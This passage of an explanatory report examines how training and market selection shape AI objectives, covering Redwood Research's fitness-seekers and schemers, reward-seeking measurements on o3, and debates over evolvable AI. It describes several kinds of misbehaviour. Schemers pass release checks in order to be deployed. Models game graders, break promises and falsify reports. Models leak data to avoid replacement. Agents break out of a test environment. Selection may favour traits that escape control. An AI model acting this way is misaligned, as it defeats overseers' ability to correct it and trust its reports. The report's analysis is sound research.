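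Only the predicting network with replay came close to matching people's judgements. The REINFORCE networks increasingly took whichever action was rewarded more often in each situation. This is the best strategy for a single copy, but it is fatal to the lineage when every copy faces the same risk.

The REINFORCE network with replay nevertheless kept the rule best in the sandbox. Its stored history still contained far more conduct states than task states for those situations, which probably explains why it still chose conduct almost every time. This objective had one of the highest growth regrets but produced the fewest violations here, so a low growth regret does not guarantee good conduct. The network also behaved well only at familiar stakes. When the researchers doubled the task stakes beyond the highest value in training, with u_C at 2.5, it broke the rule 69 per cent of the time, compared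 with 9 per cent for the predicting network with replay.

Brennan and colleagues also gave one predicting network without replay an extra input that marked the situations where people never reward the task. At the doubled stakes, this network broke the rule 43 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for the same network without the marker. Marking a boundary in a network's input therefore doesn't ensure that the network will stay within it in new situations.

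These networks are tiny, with two hidden layers of 32 units, and the researchers leave open whether language models would behave similarly. To test this, they propose training a model first on human judgements and then with a scorer that checks only the task, or in the opposite order. Their theory does not cover agents that deceive their evaluators or change the criteria for reward, and its agents cannot ask for clarification or defer to a person. The learned policy converges on whatever its environment rewards, so if the people who give the rewards judge badly, it learns their bad judgement just as reliably.

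### Gamblers and investors

The mathematics of matching first became known through gambling. In 1956, John Kelly worked out how a gambler should bet to make wealth grow as fast as possible over many rounds. Each pound corresponds to a copy, and the result of a race affects every pound bet on it, just as a shared risk affects every copy. Kelly's criterion is to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth. A gambler who must bet all their money on a two-horse race should therefore put 80 per cent of it on a horse with an 80 per cent chance of winning and the rest on the other. The odds don't affect this split, because they add the same amount to the expected growth rate whatever the split is.

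A gambler may not be aiming for fast growth. Brennan and Lo note the economist Paul Samuelson's objection that Kelly's criterion suits only people who value each doubling of wealth equally. A gambler who cares more about avoiding losses would be right to ignore the criterion, even though other gamblers may end up far richer.

Economists have used a similar argument to ask who survives in markets. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) begins with Armen Alchian's 1950 remark: "Realized profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability." On this view, a firm or investor can survive without aiming at profit.

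Blume and Easley (1992), in *Evolution and market behavior*, applied the idea to investors whose trades set the prices. Suppose there are two assets, each paying out in only one of two states, and everyone reinvests the same share of their wealth. When a state occurs, each investor's wealth is multiplied by the share they had placed on the asset that pays out, divided by that asset's price. The price is the same for everyone, so it cancels out when we compare two investors. Over time, wealth moves to whoever divides it between the assets in proportions closest to the true probabilities. An investor with correct beliefs who maximises the expected logarithm of wealth matches those probabilities exactly.

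An investor with correct beliefs may not survive if her objective is something other than maximising long-run growth. Suppose two states have true probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent. A cautious investor knows this but always splits her money 60/40 to limit her losses. Her rival wrongly believes that the first state has a probability of 85 per cent and splits his money 85/15. Her growth regret is 0.092 and his is 0.009. After ten typical rounds, her wealth relative to his has fallen to 44 per cent of its starting level.

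This disadvantage depends on the fixed rate of saving. In 2000, Alvaro Sandroni studied investors who choose how much to save as well as what to buy, in markets where they can trade on every possible event. Among equally patient investors, those with correct beliefs eventually dominate whatever their attitude to risk, so cautious and bold investors can both survive. People buy less future income for events they consider unlikely, so investors with wrong beliefs keep giving up income in the events that actually happen, and their share of wealth shrinks.

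## Can selection tell apart objectives that produce the same behaviour?

Selection acts on behaviour, so it cannot separate objectives that lead to the same actions, such as a taste for sweetness and a taste for calories in a world where all sweet things are nourishing. AI developers face a version of this problem because they train models in one set of situations and use them in another. Two models can earn the same scores in training for different reasons, then act differently after release.

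In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed the *behavioral selection model* to predict which motivations training will produce. In their model, selection acts on *cognitive patterns*, which are pieces of computation inside an AI that influence its actions. A pattern gains influence when the actions it causes get it selected. Reinforcement learning selects patterns within a single network by strengthening whatever led to a high reward, so the model doesn't need a population of agents.

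### A causal graph for a coding agent

Mallen and Shlegeris use a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. For a coding agent, the main chain could look like this:

1. The agent writes some code.
2. The code passes a set of automatic tests.
3. The agent receives a high reward.
4. Training strengthens the patterns that produced the code.
5. Those patterns influence what the agent does in deployment, when people use it for real work.
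6. The agent's work has further effects on the world, perhaps for decades.

The first step also affects whether the code does what the user wanted, but this influences the reward only through the tests.

In this model, a pattern's fitness is its influence at step 5. Its motivation can be any point on the graph, and the model is used to identify which motivations lead to actions that bring about step 5.

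### Three equally fit kinds of motivation

*Fitness-Seekers* (Mallen, Redwood Research, January 2026) describes three main families of motivation that can all produce the fittest behaviour. A *fitness-seeker* wants influence in deployment for its own sake, or something just before it in the chain, such as reward. A *schemer* wants something further along the chain, at step 6, and seeks selection as a means to it. A *kludge* is a collection of narrower drives, such as liking to see tests pass and to please the user, that together lead to the same actions.

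Each family has many members. One fitness-seeker might want a high reward for the current episode, which is the stretch of work that a single reward covers. Another might want a high *return* for each action, meaning the sum of the rewards that follow it:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount on later rewards. If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discount, every action in the episode has the same return, and the two fitness-seekers behave identically. Their behaviour can differ if training uses conflicting criteria to score different actions. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* adds a reward-seeker that has a wider notion of itself and might want reward for every model that shares its weights.

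### How a flawed test removes the intended motivation

Suppose a developer trains a coding agent on 100 tasks. Ninety have sound tests. Each of the other ten has a faulty test that rejects the program the user asked for and accepts a wrong one. Four patterns compete for influence:

- *Service* wants the user to have a working program, as the developer intended.
- *Score* wants the highest possible score on the current task.
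- *Fortran* wants most of the world's software to be in the programming language Fortran by 2050, and expects to have more say in this if it is deployed.
- *Habit* likes passing tests, tidy code and confident summaries.

Service passes 90 of the 100 tasks, and the other three patterns pass all of them. As a simplification, we can treat each pattern's score as its fitness and assume that its share of influence follows the same rule as a type's share of a population.

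| Pattern | Training score | Share at the start | Share after 50 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Service | 90 | 60% | 0.8% |
| Habit | 100 | 25% | 62.0% |
| Score | 100 | 10% | 24.8% |
| Fortran | 100 | 5% | 12.4% |

The intended motivation nearly disappears, although it began with most of the influence and failed only one task in ten. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about real training. If the automatic grader that scores a model's output departs from what developers intend, training pushes directly against the intended action.

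Selection does not separate the other three patterns, which remain in their original ratio of 5 to 2 to 1. Repairing the ten tests before training would save Service, but all four shares would then stay at their starting values, and unwanted patterns would still have 40 per cent of the influence.

Developers can also tell the model during training that it may exploit faulty tests, a method known as *inoculation prompting*. A model whose objective is to follow instructions can then earn full reward. According to Højmark and colleagues, this reduces the problem but can still lead to undesirable behaviour in new situations.

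### Identical scores, different behaviour in deployment

The four patterns behave differently once the agent meets situations that training never included.

| Pattern | Nobody will score the work | The developers guarantee full marks for a blank file | A government asks which language to use for all its software |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Service | Writes a working program | Writes a working program | Recommends the most suitable one |
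| Score | Has nothing to aim for, unless it assumes that a score will follow | Hands in a blank file | Recommends whatever it expects a grader to like |
| Fortran | Writes a working program if this helps to keep it in use | Writes a working program, because a blank file might get it replaced | Recommends Fortran |
| Habit | Writes tidy code that passes its own tests | Writes tidy code as usual | Recommends the one it usually writes in, with great confidence |

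The difference matters even for misbehaviour that developers have already seen. Score and Habit both exploit faulty tests, so a developer who counted only those cases would treat them alike. But a capable agent that wants a high score has a reason to look for ways of getting one that nobody foresaw. Redwood Research suspects that kludges are less dangerous because they are less ambitious and depend more on familiar circumstances to act coherently.

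### What decides among equally fit objectives

In the example, the starting shares decide the outcome. Language models first learn to predict large amounts of text, a stage called pretraining, and reinforcement learning then strengthens or weakens tendencies the model already has. A motivation that comes easily to a pretrained model therefore has a head start over an equally fit one that training would have to build from scratch.

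Selection may also favour simpler objectives, because a single goal that applies everywhere gets reinforced on every task, whereas each drive in a kludge gets reinforced only where it is useful. Redwood Research considers this a reason to expect fitness-seekers or schemers. The advantage could be small, though. An agent that wants a high score still has to learn how to write a sorting program, along with nearly everything else a kludge has to learn. A single goal makes the whole agent simpler only if it replaces much of that detail.

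Schemers are at a disadvantage on speed. The Fortran pattern has to reason from its distant goal to the need for deployment, then to the need for a high score. In training it always reaches the same conclusion, so the reasoning uses computation without improving the score. If this lowered the pattern's score by one point in 100, its share after 50 rounds would be 7.9 per cent instead of 12.4. Redwood Research suggests that such unused reasoning may fade away, leaving an agent that just wants to be selected.

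Developers select again when they choose which trained model to release. Suppose the four shares are shares of a large batch of trained models, each with one motivation. The developer's checks catch 90 per cent of the Score and Habit models, but no Service models and no Fortran models, which behave well in order to be released. Among the models that pass, Fortran's share rises from 12 to 57 per cent, while Service makes up only 3.5 per cent. Redwood Research warns that removing the misaligned models that are easy to notice can leave those that are hard to notice. The risk is greatest when training has already made the intended motivation rare. If the developer had repaired the tests first, Service would make up 88 per cent of the models that pass.

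### Experiments with matched behaviour

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested agents in simple game worlds where two goals usually coincide. In one world, a mouse earns reward for reaching cheese, but on many levels it would do just as well by heading for a dish. Every training method produced mice that scored highly on those levels. On levels where the cheese and the dish required different actions, some mice did poorly at getting the cheese but could still reach the dish, although no mouse had ever been rewarded for reaching it. These mice seem to have kept their skills but applied them to the wrong goal.

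A model's starting tendencies can determine which goal it learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small language model on different documents before the main training. One set attributed a taste for certain cheeses to valuing affordability, and the other attributed the same taste to pro-American values. They then trained both copies on identical conversations, which included preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the first copy preferred affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

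The conversations fitted both values, so the earlier documents must have caused the difference. But Li and colleagues wrote those documents to connect the cheeses to a particular value. Ordinary pretraining text contains no such explanation for most of what a model later learns, and its influence is harder to predict. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) also reports that a behaviour carries over to new settings better when training includes the reason for it. Its three toy cases were putting final answers in a box, showing concern for animal welfare, and resisting shutdown.

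These experiments show how hidden differences arise, and Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to measure them. A model whose objective is to please its grader behaves the same as one whose objective is to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore changed models' beliefs about the grader by training two copies of each model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned, for example, that the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and the company's leadership prefers single ones, while the other learned the reverse. A model is *reward-seeking* in their sense if each copy follows the preference it learned for the grader.

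The researchers checked the method on three versions of an open model that they had trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right target in most cases. The exception was the version trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks when the two disagreed. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

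They then tested four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the job | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
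| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The change of belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and raised them nearly 70-fold in the late one. A second task, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar pattern. On questions of coding style, the grader's influence also grew during training when averaged over 14 sets of tasks, though the growth was clear on some sets and uncertain on others. Conflicts between the other authorities changed much less. The researchers examined several explanations, including that later versions had simply absorbed the documents better, and found none sufficient.

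The measurement separates motivations that depend on beliefs about the grader from those that don't. It can therefore distinguish Score, which would follow the grader, from Service, which would not. But Fortran would also follow the grader for as long as it expected to benefit, so the measurement cannot distinguish it from Score. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their definition covers both agents that want reward for its own sake and agents that want it as a means to something else.

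### Instrumental convergence

The Fortran pattern seeks a high score so that it will be deployed, and a pattern that wanted all software to be in Cobol, or all the world's rivers to be clean, would have the same reason to seek one. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) illustrates this with a chess robot that wants to win as many games as possible against good players. The robot can't win games while it is switched off, so it has a reason to protect itself even though its goal doesn't mention survival.

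*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) separates two claims. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that some intermediate goals help with so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom finds the word "drive" misleading for these intermediate goals because it suggests an inner urge, whereas people can have good reason to do something, such as file a tax return, without feeling an urge to do it.

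Survival and keeping one's final goals unchanged are both convergent goals. An agent that wants to promote Fortran, for example, has reason to keep that goal, because it will do less for Fortran if it loses it. Bostrom considers keeping final goals unchanged more fundamental than survival for software, which can copy itself. The work can continue without the original agent if a copy has the same goal, but not if the agent survives with a different one.

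He also lists cases in which an agent may deliberately change its final goals. It may want to become a different kind of agent, or others may care what its goals are. It may drop a part of its goal that takes a lot of memory to store and rarely affects its decisions. If others can see its goals, it may adopt the goal of keeping its promises to get better deals, much as the owner in the duopoly gained by hiring a manager who cared about volume.

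The argument applies only to agents whose goals extend into the future. A score-seeking agent cares about the current task and has little reason to care what happens afterwards. Current models can nevertheless act to avoid replacement. Li and colleagues tested models in the role of a company's email agent, which learns that it may be replaced and could prevent this by harmful means, such as leaking company data. They wrote documents explaining how fear of termination can distort judgement. When they combined these documents with example conversations, the average rate of harmful actions fell from 68 to 5 per cent in one model and from 54 to 7 per cent in another. With example conversations that included written-out reasoning, but without the documents, the rates were 48 and 14 per cent.

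This supports Omohundro's qualification that training can counteract such tendencies. We can't tell from the lower rates which new motivation the model has, since several would lead it to accept being replaced in a test.

### Does selection leave only survival?

Since so many goals lead to survival, selection might eventually remove every other goal. In the forum post *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, Berglas argues that every agent has one ultimate goal, to exist. In his view, an apple tree makes apples because people look after trees that do, and an AI makes paperclips because its owners would otherwise turn it off. He argues that once people lose control, making paperclips is a waste. If one of several paperclip-making AIs accidentally lost its goal and wanted only to exist, it would save the resources its rivals spend on paperclips and would in time displace them.

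The arithmetic supports him if making paperclips uses up resources in every generation. An AI that spends 1 per cent of its resources on them grows about 1 per cent more slowly than one that makes none. In a large population, AIs that pursue only survival would then rise from 1 per cent to half in about 460 generations, or 15 months for software that copied itself every day.

Several people who replied to the post pointed out that a paperclip maker need not behave this way. If competition threatens its future output, a sufficiently patient one will put off making paperclips and devote everything to survival. It then behaves exactly like the pure survivor and has the same fitness. Impatient paperclip makers still lose, so selection favours patience, but it does not distinguish between patient agents that want paperclips, Fortran or clean rivers.

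Berglas could answer that a goal nobody acts on will decay. If one copy in 1,000 loses the goal in each generation, half the population will have lost it after about 690 generations. But software can compare a copy with the original and correct errors, and an agent that wants to keep its goal has a reason to do so. Mutation could also replace paperclips with some other distant goal that survival serves equally well. As another respondent noted, selection takes time and repeated copying, so it reveals little about the goals of a newly built AI.

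The argument therefore shows that competition selects against goals that put agents at a disadvantage, not that only one goal can remain. It also leaves out proxies, such as the preference for unfamiliar actions that helped Singh and colleagues' worm-eating agents. Selection can favour behaviour that helps agents survive even if they have no concept of survival.

If its rivals never go away, the patient paperclip maker may never be able to make paperclips safely. Its objective could then spread through the whole population without producing a single paperclip.

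### Agents that reconsider their goals

The behavioral selection model is most informative about the motivations an AI has when training ends, but an AI that reflects on its goals may change them. Mallen has since acknowledged that his model leaves out reflection and deliberation, and that these might be the main cause of AI motivations. He compares AI systems to people, who get many of their motives from culture rather than from selection among their distant ancestors. AI systems may go through something similar as they get better at remembering, learning during use and communicating with other copies. He thinks current systems are too unstable over very long tasks for this to have gone far.

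Redwood Research gives two reasons to doubt that fitness-seeking would survive reflection. First, an agent that mostly wants reward now may also care slightly about the distant future, and that concern gives it more reason to shape what it will want later than its desire for immediate reward does. Second, concepts such as reward become unclear in unfamiliar situations. For example, an agent with complete control over its own scoring would have to decide what a high score means.

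Kludges may change too. Omohundro argued that self-improving systems will try to clarify their goals and express them as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (2009) gives the example of a chess program that also has the goal of playing checkers and must decide how much each game matters. An agent with the Habit pattern would have to weigh tidy code against passing tests. If the two never conflicted in training, every weighting earned the same score, so selection had no influence on which one the agent would choose.

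## Are deployed AI systems under selection of this kind?

Training selects among motivations inside a single network. After the network is released, customers decide how many copies run, companies decide which versions to retire, and other developers decide which models to build on. This process counts as natural selection if it meets the usual conditions of variation, inheritance and differences in fitness. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, takes these conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin.

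AI systems already meet all three conditions, at least loosely. But selection can spread an objective only if one system passes it to the next, and much of what they pass on is a capability or a style rather than an objective.

### What gets copied

Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out that each new model adds to the variation selection can act on. But a company that serves a million users with the same weights and prompt is running a million identical agents, so selection among them changes nothing. Differences arise when someone fine-tunes the weights (trains them further on new examples), merges them with another model's weights, or changes the prompt, memory or tools.

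| What people copy | What the copy inherits | Does the objective pass on? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A released model, onto more servers | All the weights | Yes |
| A model, for fine-tuning or merging | Weights, which then change | Probably, unless the new training works against it |
| A training procedure, for a new model | Data, methods and graders | Not directly, but similar training may produce a similar one |
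| A prompt or memory, into another model | Instructions and notes | The wording does, but its effect may differ |
| A feature of a rival's product | The feature | No |

The third row is easy to overlook. A faulty test that removed the intended motivation from one coding agent will probably do the same to the next if the developer reuses it, even though no weights pass between the agents. There is some evidence for the fourth row from the simulations by Willis and colleagues, where the same Collective instruction led to much more cooperation when given to one model than to another.

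Copying between rivals also weakens selection on objectives. Suppose one assistant becomes popular because it remembers its users' projects. Its competitors add the same feature, and its advantage disappears before its objective has spread. Boudry and Friederich argue that when improvements move freely between lineages, lines of descent become tangled and natural selection "loses traction".

Developers can also change a trait between one version and the next. In an invented example, half of all assistants flatter their users, and each assistant that flatters leaves 1.1 successors for every one left by one that doesn't. Selection alone would raise the flattering share from 50 to 52.4 per cent in one generation. If developers train the flattery out of one in five of the flattering assistants' successors, the share falls to 41.9 per cent. Flattery would eventually disappear if they removed it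 from more than one in eleven of these successors. Developers who train new models on users' ratings may instead add flattery to assistants whose predecessors had none.

### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), argues that the most influential future AI systems will probably be selfish. His argument has four main premises:

1. AI systems vary, retain traits from earlier systems and differ in fitness, so natural selection can act on them.
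2. Competition among companies and armies weakens human control, so selection shapes AI systems more than their designers do.
3. Selfish agents spread better than agents that put others first.
4. The mechanisms that support altruism among people and animals will not make AI systems altruistic towards people.

To support the second premise, Hendrycks describes a company whose AI writes advertisements. People check its work carefully at first, then stop after months without a mistake. Later they replace detailed instructions with an open-ended request for a new campaign, and eventually they may give the AI a bank account and the power to hire and fire. In this scenario, companies that refuse to hand over control in this way lose to competitors that do.

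This plausibly explains how people come to delegate tasks, but a company that lets an AI run its advertising can still choose which AI to buy next year. For the second premise to hold, people must also lose control over which systems get copied. Hendrycks expects this to happen when AI systems develop their own successors, or persuade people that switching them off is unnecessary.

The third premise depends partly on how many options an agent has. An agent told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so the second will sometimes do better. How much this helps it spread depends on the penalty. Suppose rule-breaking makes a model's copies multiply 2 per cent faster per generation, with a 1 per cent chance per generation that a regulator finds out. If the regulator withdraws only the copies it catches, about one in a hundred each generation, the model keeps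 roughly half its advantage. If the regulator withdraws the whole model, all the copies are lost together. The model has an even chance of lasting 69 generations, by which time it will have almost quadrupled relative to its rivals, but it is certain to be withdrawn eventually. Other rule-breaking models may replace it if developers keep producing them.

For the fourth premise, Hendrycks considers reciprocity, kinship, group selection and moral reasoning. An agent benefits from returning favours only if its partner can do something for it later. Current AI systems need people to supply their electricity, hardware and customers, so this premise applies mainly to systems that could manage without people.

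Hendrycks also writes that millions or billions of AI generations could pass in a human lifetime because software can copy and modify itself so quickly. That applies to software that copies itself without waiting for anyone's decision. When people choose each new version, a generation takes as long as they need to build and compare the candidates.

### Domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but consider them only a minimum. They borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith in which populations can be more or less Darwinian. The clearest cases have plenty of variation, accurate but imperfect copying, and small changes that accumulate over generations. Marginal cases include empires that grow at different rates without clearly reproducing, and most computer viruses, which copy themselves without mutating.

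Boudry and Friederich think AI is also far from the clearest cases, because engineers can predict some of the effects of a change and may replace a whole design at once. They compare this to domestication, in which breeders decide which animals reproduce and can favour docile, obedient ones. AI developers can do the same with their systems. Even fierce competition between companies need not produce aggressive AI, since the companies compete to supply what their customers want. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be very dangerous if they reproduced on their own and competed without human supervision.

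The comparison is persuasive about who does the selecting, but breeders can control the copying and still get results they don't want, because they select for what they can measure. adaptivesoftware's *The artificial life lesson* gives several examples from GenProg, a system that repairs computer programs by evolving them. When a test checked whether a program's output was in sorted order, GenProg evolved a program that returned an empty list. When another test compared the output with a file of correct answers, it evolved a program that deleted the file.

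### What an audience rewards

Whether markets favour well-behaved AI also depends on what customers notice. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Other language models played the customers, voters and followers who chose between competing messages. El and Zou then trained the writing models further on this audience's reactions.

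| Audience | Competitive gain | Change in behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Voters | 4.9% larger share of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Followers | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

The models became less honest despite instructions to stay truthful. These percentages are changes, not rates, so the near tripling of disinformation on social media doesn't mean that most posts contained any.

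The experiment shows that training a model to please an audience can make it more deceptive. It doesn't show an evolving population, because no model left more copies than another and no lineages competed over generations. El and Zou studied what this report calls the inner loop. They also measured what the models wrote rather than what goals they had, so a model may have learned to make striking claims because they win votes, without acquiring the goal of misleading anyone.

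Deception could spread by selection among deployed models only if users stayed longer with the more deceptive models and developers built on those models or copied their training. Researchers could test this by recording how often each model deceives, how many users stay with it and which later models descend from it. They would need data from several releases to separate the effect of deception from that of price or ability.

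### Facts and definitions

Hendrycks and his critics disagree partly about words. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's information at others' expense, whatever the agent intends. An AI that takes over someone's job often counts as selfish in this sense. Boudry and Friederich point out that domesticated animals can also be described in terms of selfish replicators, but in their case the selfishness is harmless. A sheep's genes spread because people want wool, and this doesn't make the sheep want power. The two sides could therefore agree on every fact about an obedient assistant that puts people out of work and still disagree about whether to call it selfish or domesticated.

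They also use "natural selection" differently, since Hendrycks applies the term wherever the minimal conditions hold, while Boudry and Friederich ask how closely a process resembles evolution in the wild. No observation could show that either usage is wrong. But a conclusion drawn from wild animals applies to AI only if AI shares the features that made those animals selfish, and the minimal conditions don't guarantee that it does.

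Other disagreements are about factual questions, such as whether people will keep control over which systems reproduce, whether customers and regulators will notice harmful behaviour soon enough to stop sales of the systems responsible, and whether breeding AI for greater ability makes it harder to control.

### Breeders and ecosystems

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the last of these questions in *PNAS* in April 2026. They call an AI system *evolvable* if its components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can evolve. In their abstract, they distinguish two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes.

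The researchers consider the breeder scenario less likely to end in catastrophe, but still risky. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a news release about the paper from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, breeding usually leaves people in control because the traits they want, such as higher milk yield in cows, don't help animals escape. Developers, by contrast, select AI for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people. The release adds that, unless control over reproduction is perfect, selection most strongly favors traits that enable escape, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

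How soon this matters depends on the length of a generation. Suppose one AI system in a million has a heritable trait that lets it avoid controls and so multiply 10 per cent faster than the rest. Systems with the trait would make up half the population after about 145 generations, which is 36 years if a generation lasts three months but only six days if it lasts an hour. This assumes that nobody discovers the trait and removes it, though people are much more likely to do so over 36 years than over six days.

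Evidence about the ecosystem scenario comes from simulated worlds. In Tierra, which Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago, short self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) credits Tierra as the first work to show complex evolution in computer programs. Ray gave the programs no task. Some evolved into parasites, which saved space by leaving out the copying instructions and used their neighbours' instead. As The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* recounts, hosts then evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, followed by cheats that exploited them.

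Avida, a later system, kept each program in its own protected memory and rewarded it for solving logic problems. Adaptation and conflict appeared there too. In experiments, conflict between hosts and parasites led to more complex programs than evolved without parasites.

Tierra is good evidence that cheating can evolve without anyone selecting for it. It is weaker evidence about objectives, because its programs didn't learn or represent goals. Ray also supplied a program that could already copy itself and a world in which one program could use another's code. Müller and his co-authors later debated with Boudry whether deployed AI systems will operate in such a world.

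### How close is the ecosystem scenario?

In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) and a shorter letter to *PNAS*, Boudry argues that Müller et al. overstate how close we are to uncontrolled AI evolution. He agrees that such evolution would be dangerous, and that the outcome depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answer that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests can miss rare failures. A model that fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses has a 90 per cent chance of passing 1,000 tests without a failure, yet it will fail about 100 times in a million uses. Boudry answers in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always relied on behaviour, since people bred dogs for thousands of years without knowing any genetics. That is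 true, but a fault in a widely used model is present in every copy, so it can harm many more people than a fault in one dog.

Müller and colleagues think a system that can deceive people gains leverage over them, which could help it copy itself. Boudry replies that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because success doesn't affect its future copies. He says a moth with deceptive wings doesn't know what it is doing either, but its genes spread when the deception works.

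This claim seems too strong. If flattery or false confidence keeps customers subscribing, the company runs more copies of the model and has a reason to train the next one the same way. This can happen without the model wanting it. The process is slow and depends on the decisions of a few companies, which makes it domestication, but it can still reward deception that the companies fail to notice.

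In discussing how soon the danger might come, Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly asked to, and others in which models exploited weaknesses in computers to make unauthorised copies. They acknowledge that evolution didn't produce these abilities. According to The Brighter Side of News, their original paper also said that known agents weren't capable of full self-replication and that people still maintain them. For evolution to occur, a copy must also find a computer to run on, pay for it or steal it, and survive long enough to make further copies that differ in heritable ways.

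A commenter on Boudry's essay pointed to the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 agents took part and that they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. The attack counts against Boudry's claim that today's systems are under "total domestication". But the motive METR describes is closer to seeking a high score than to trying to reproduce, and a breakout starts a lineage only if copies of the agents persist and reproduce afterwards.

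Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, suggest checking directly whether a system has an evolutionary loop. They would examine whether it can create new instances, whether its prompts, memories, tools or weights persist in later ones, how these change, what selects among them, and what access the system has to the outside world. They mention Continual Harness, an agent that revises its own prompt, skills and memory while it works. A single agent doing this is only learning, but if it copied its revised prompt, skills and memory to new agents, and agents with better versions made more copies, those versions would form a lineage. An objective written in them could then spread without any change to the model's weights.

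Boudry and his opponents disagree less about policy than about forecasts. Müller and colleagues argue that the possible harm is too serious to wait for certainty. Boudry objects that precaution also does harm, as when opposition to nuclear power prolonged the use of more harmful fossil fuels. But he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents.

### Could people and AI evolve as one unit?

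These arguments treat AI systems and people as separate populations. In *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey asks whether they could become parts of a single unit that reproduces and evolves as a whole. Animal and plant cells arose this way, from a partnership between two microbes. One of the microbes became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy.

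Rainey considers three routes. In the first, AI systems don't reproduce, but they influence which people or groups do well. He thinks current language models broadly fit this description, because developers retrain and update them while they remain in use. He calls this "persistence without descent". Whether it counts as evolution again depends partly on the definition. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* argues that populations can undergo Darwinian evolution even if their members never reproduce. If fitness is defined as an expected number of copies, a single model that developers keep updating is learning rather than evolving.

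In the second route, AI systems form their own lineages and enter partnerships with people. In the third, children inherit AI systems from their parents. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, had already described how this might happen, with someone copying the algorithms on the parents' devices to their children's. Families whose combination of people and AI did well would leave more descendants with similar combinations. Selection could then favour AI objectives that help families reproduce, whether or not those objectives improve anyone's life.

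Human generations are long, so this would take centuries. Companies could change faster. They compete, but they don't usually produce offspring that resemble them. Rainey suggests that they could if a company stored its routines, training methods and decision rules in an AI system that others could copy to new places. For example, a delivery company's system might hire drivers, set prices and open branches, each with its own copy of the system. Branches that earned more would pay for more new branches, so the system's objectives would spread with them. Rainey expects such companies to select and keep people who comply with the system's decisions.

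Rainey calls the analysis speculative, and no one has shown that companies of this kind exist. The owners of the delivery company could still change the system or stop opening branches. If they lost that power, nothing in the theory guarantees that people would remain in charge. Rainey warns that people might end up like mitochondria, essential to the whole but subordinate within it.

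## When would selection favour objectives that serve people?

Cells keep their mitochondria because they need the energy. In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler similarly expected machines to treat people kindly because they would depend on us. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) examine whether natural selection would lead to this and conclude that dependence isn't enough. AI copies that help people must also get more support from them than copies that don't.

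### Helping as insurance

Lo and Zhao's model extends Brennan and Lo's model of common risk. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. In each generation, a copy either puts all its resources into making more copies or gives up a share c of them to provide a service to people, such as public health work. Lo and Zhao call the second action "aligned", but "helping" is a plainer word because the term describes only what a copy does, whatever its motive. Each copy inherits a trait f, the probability that it helps.

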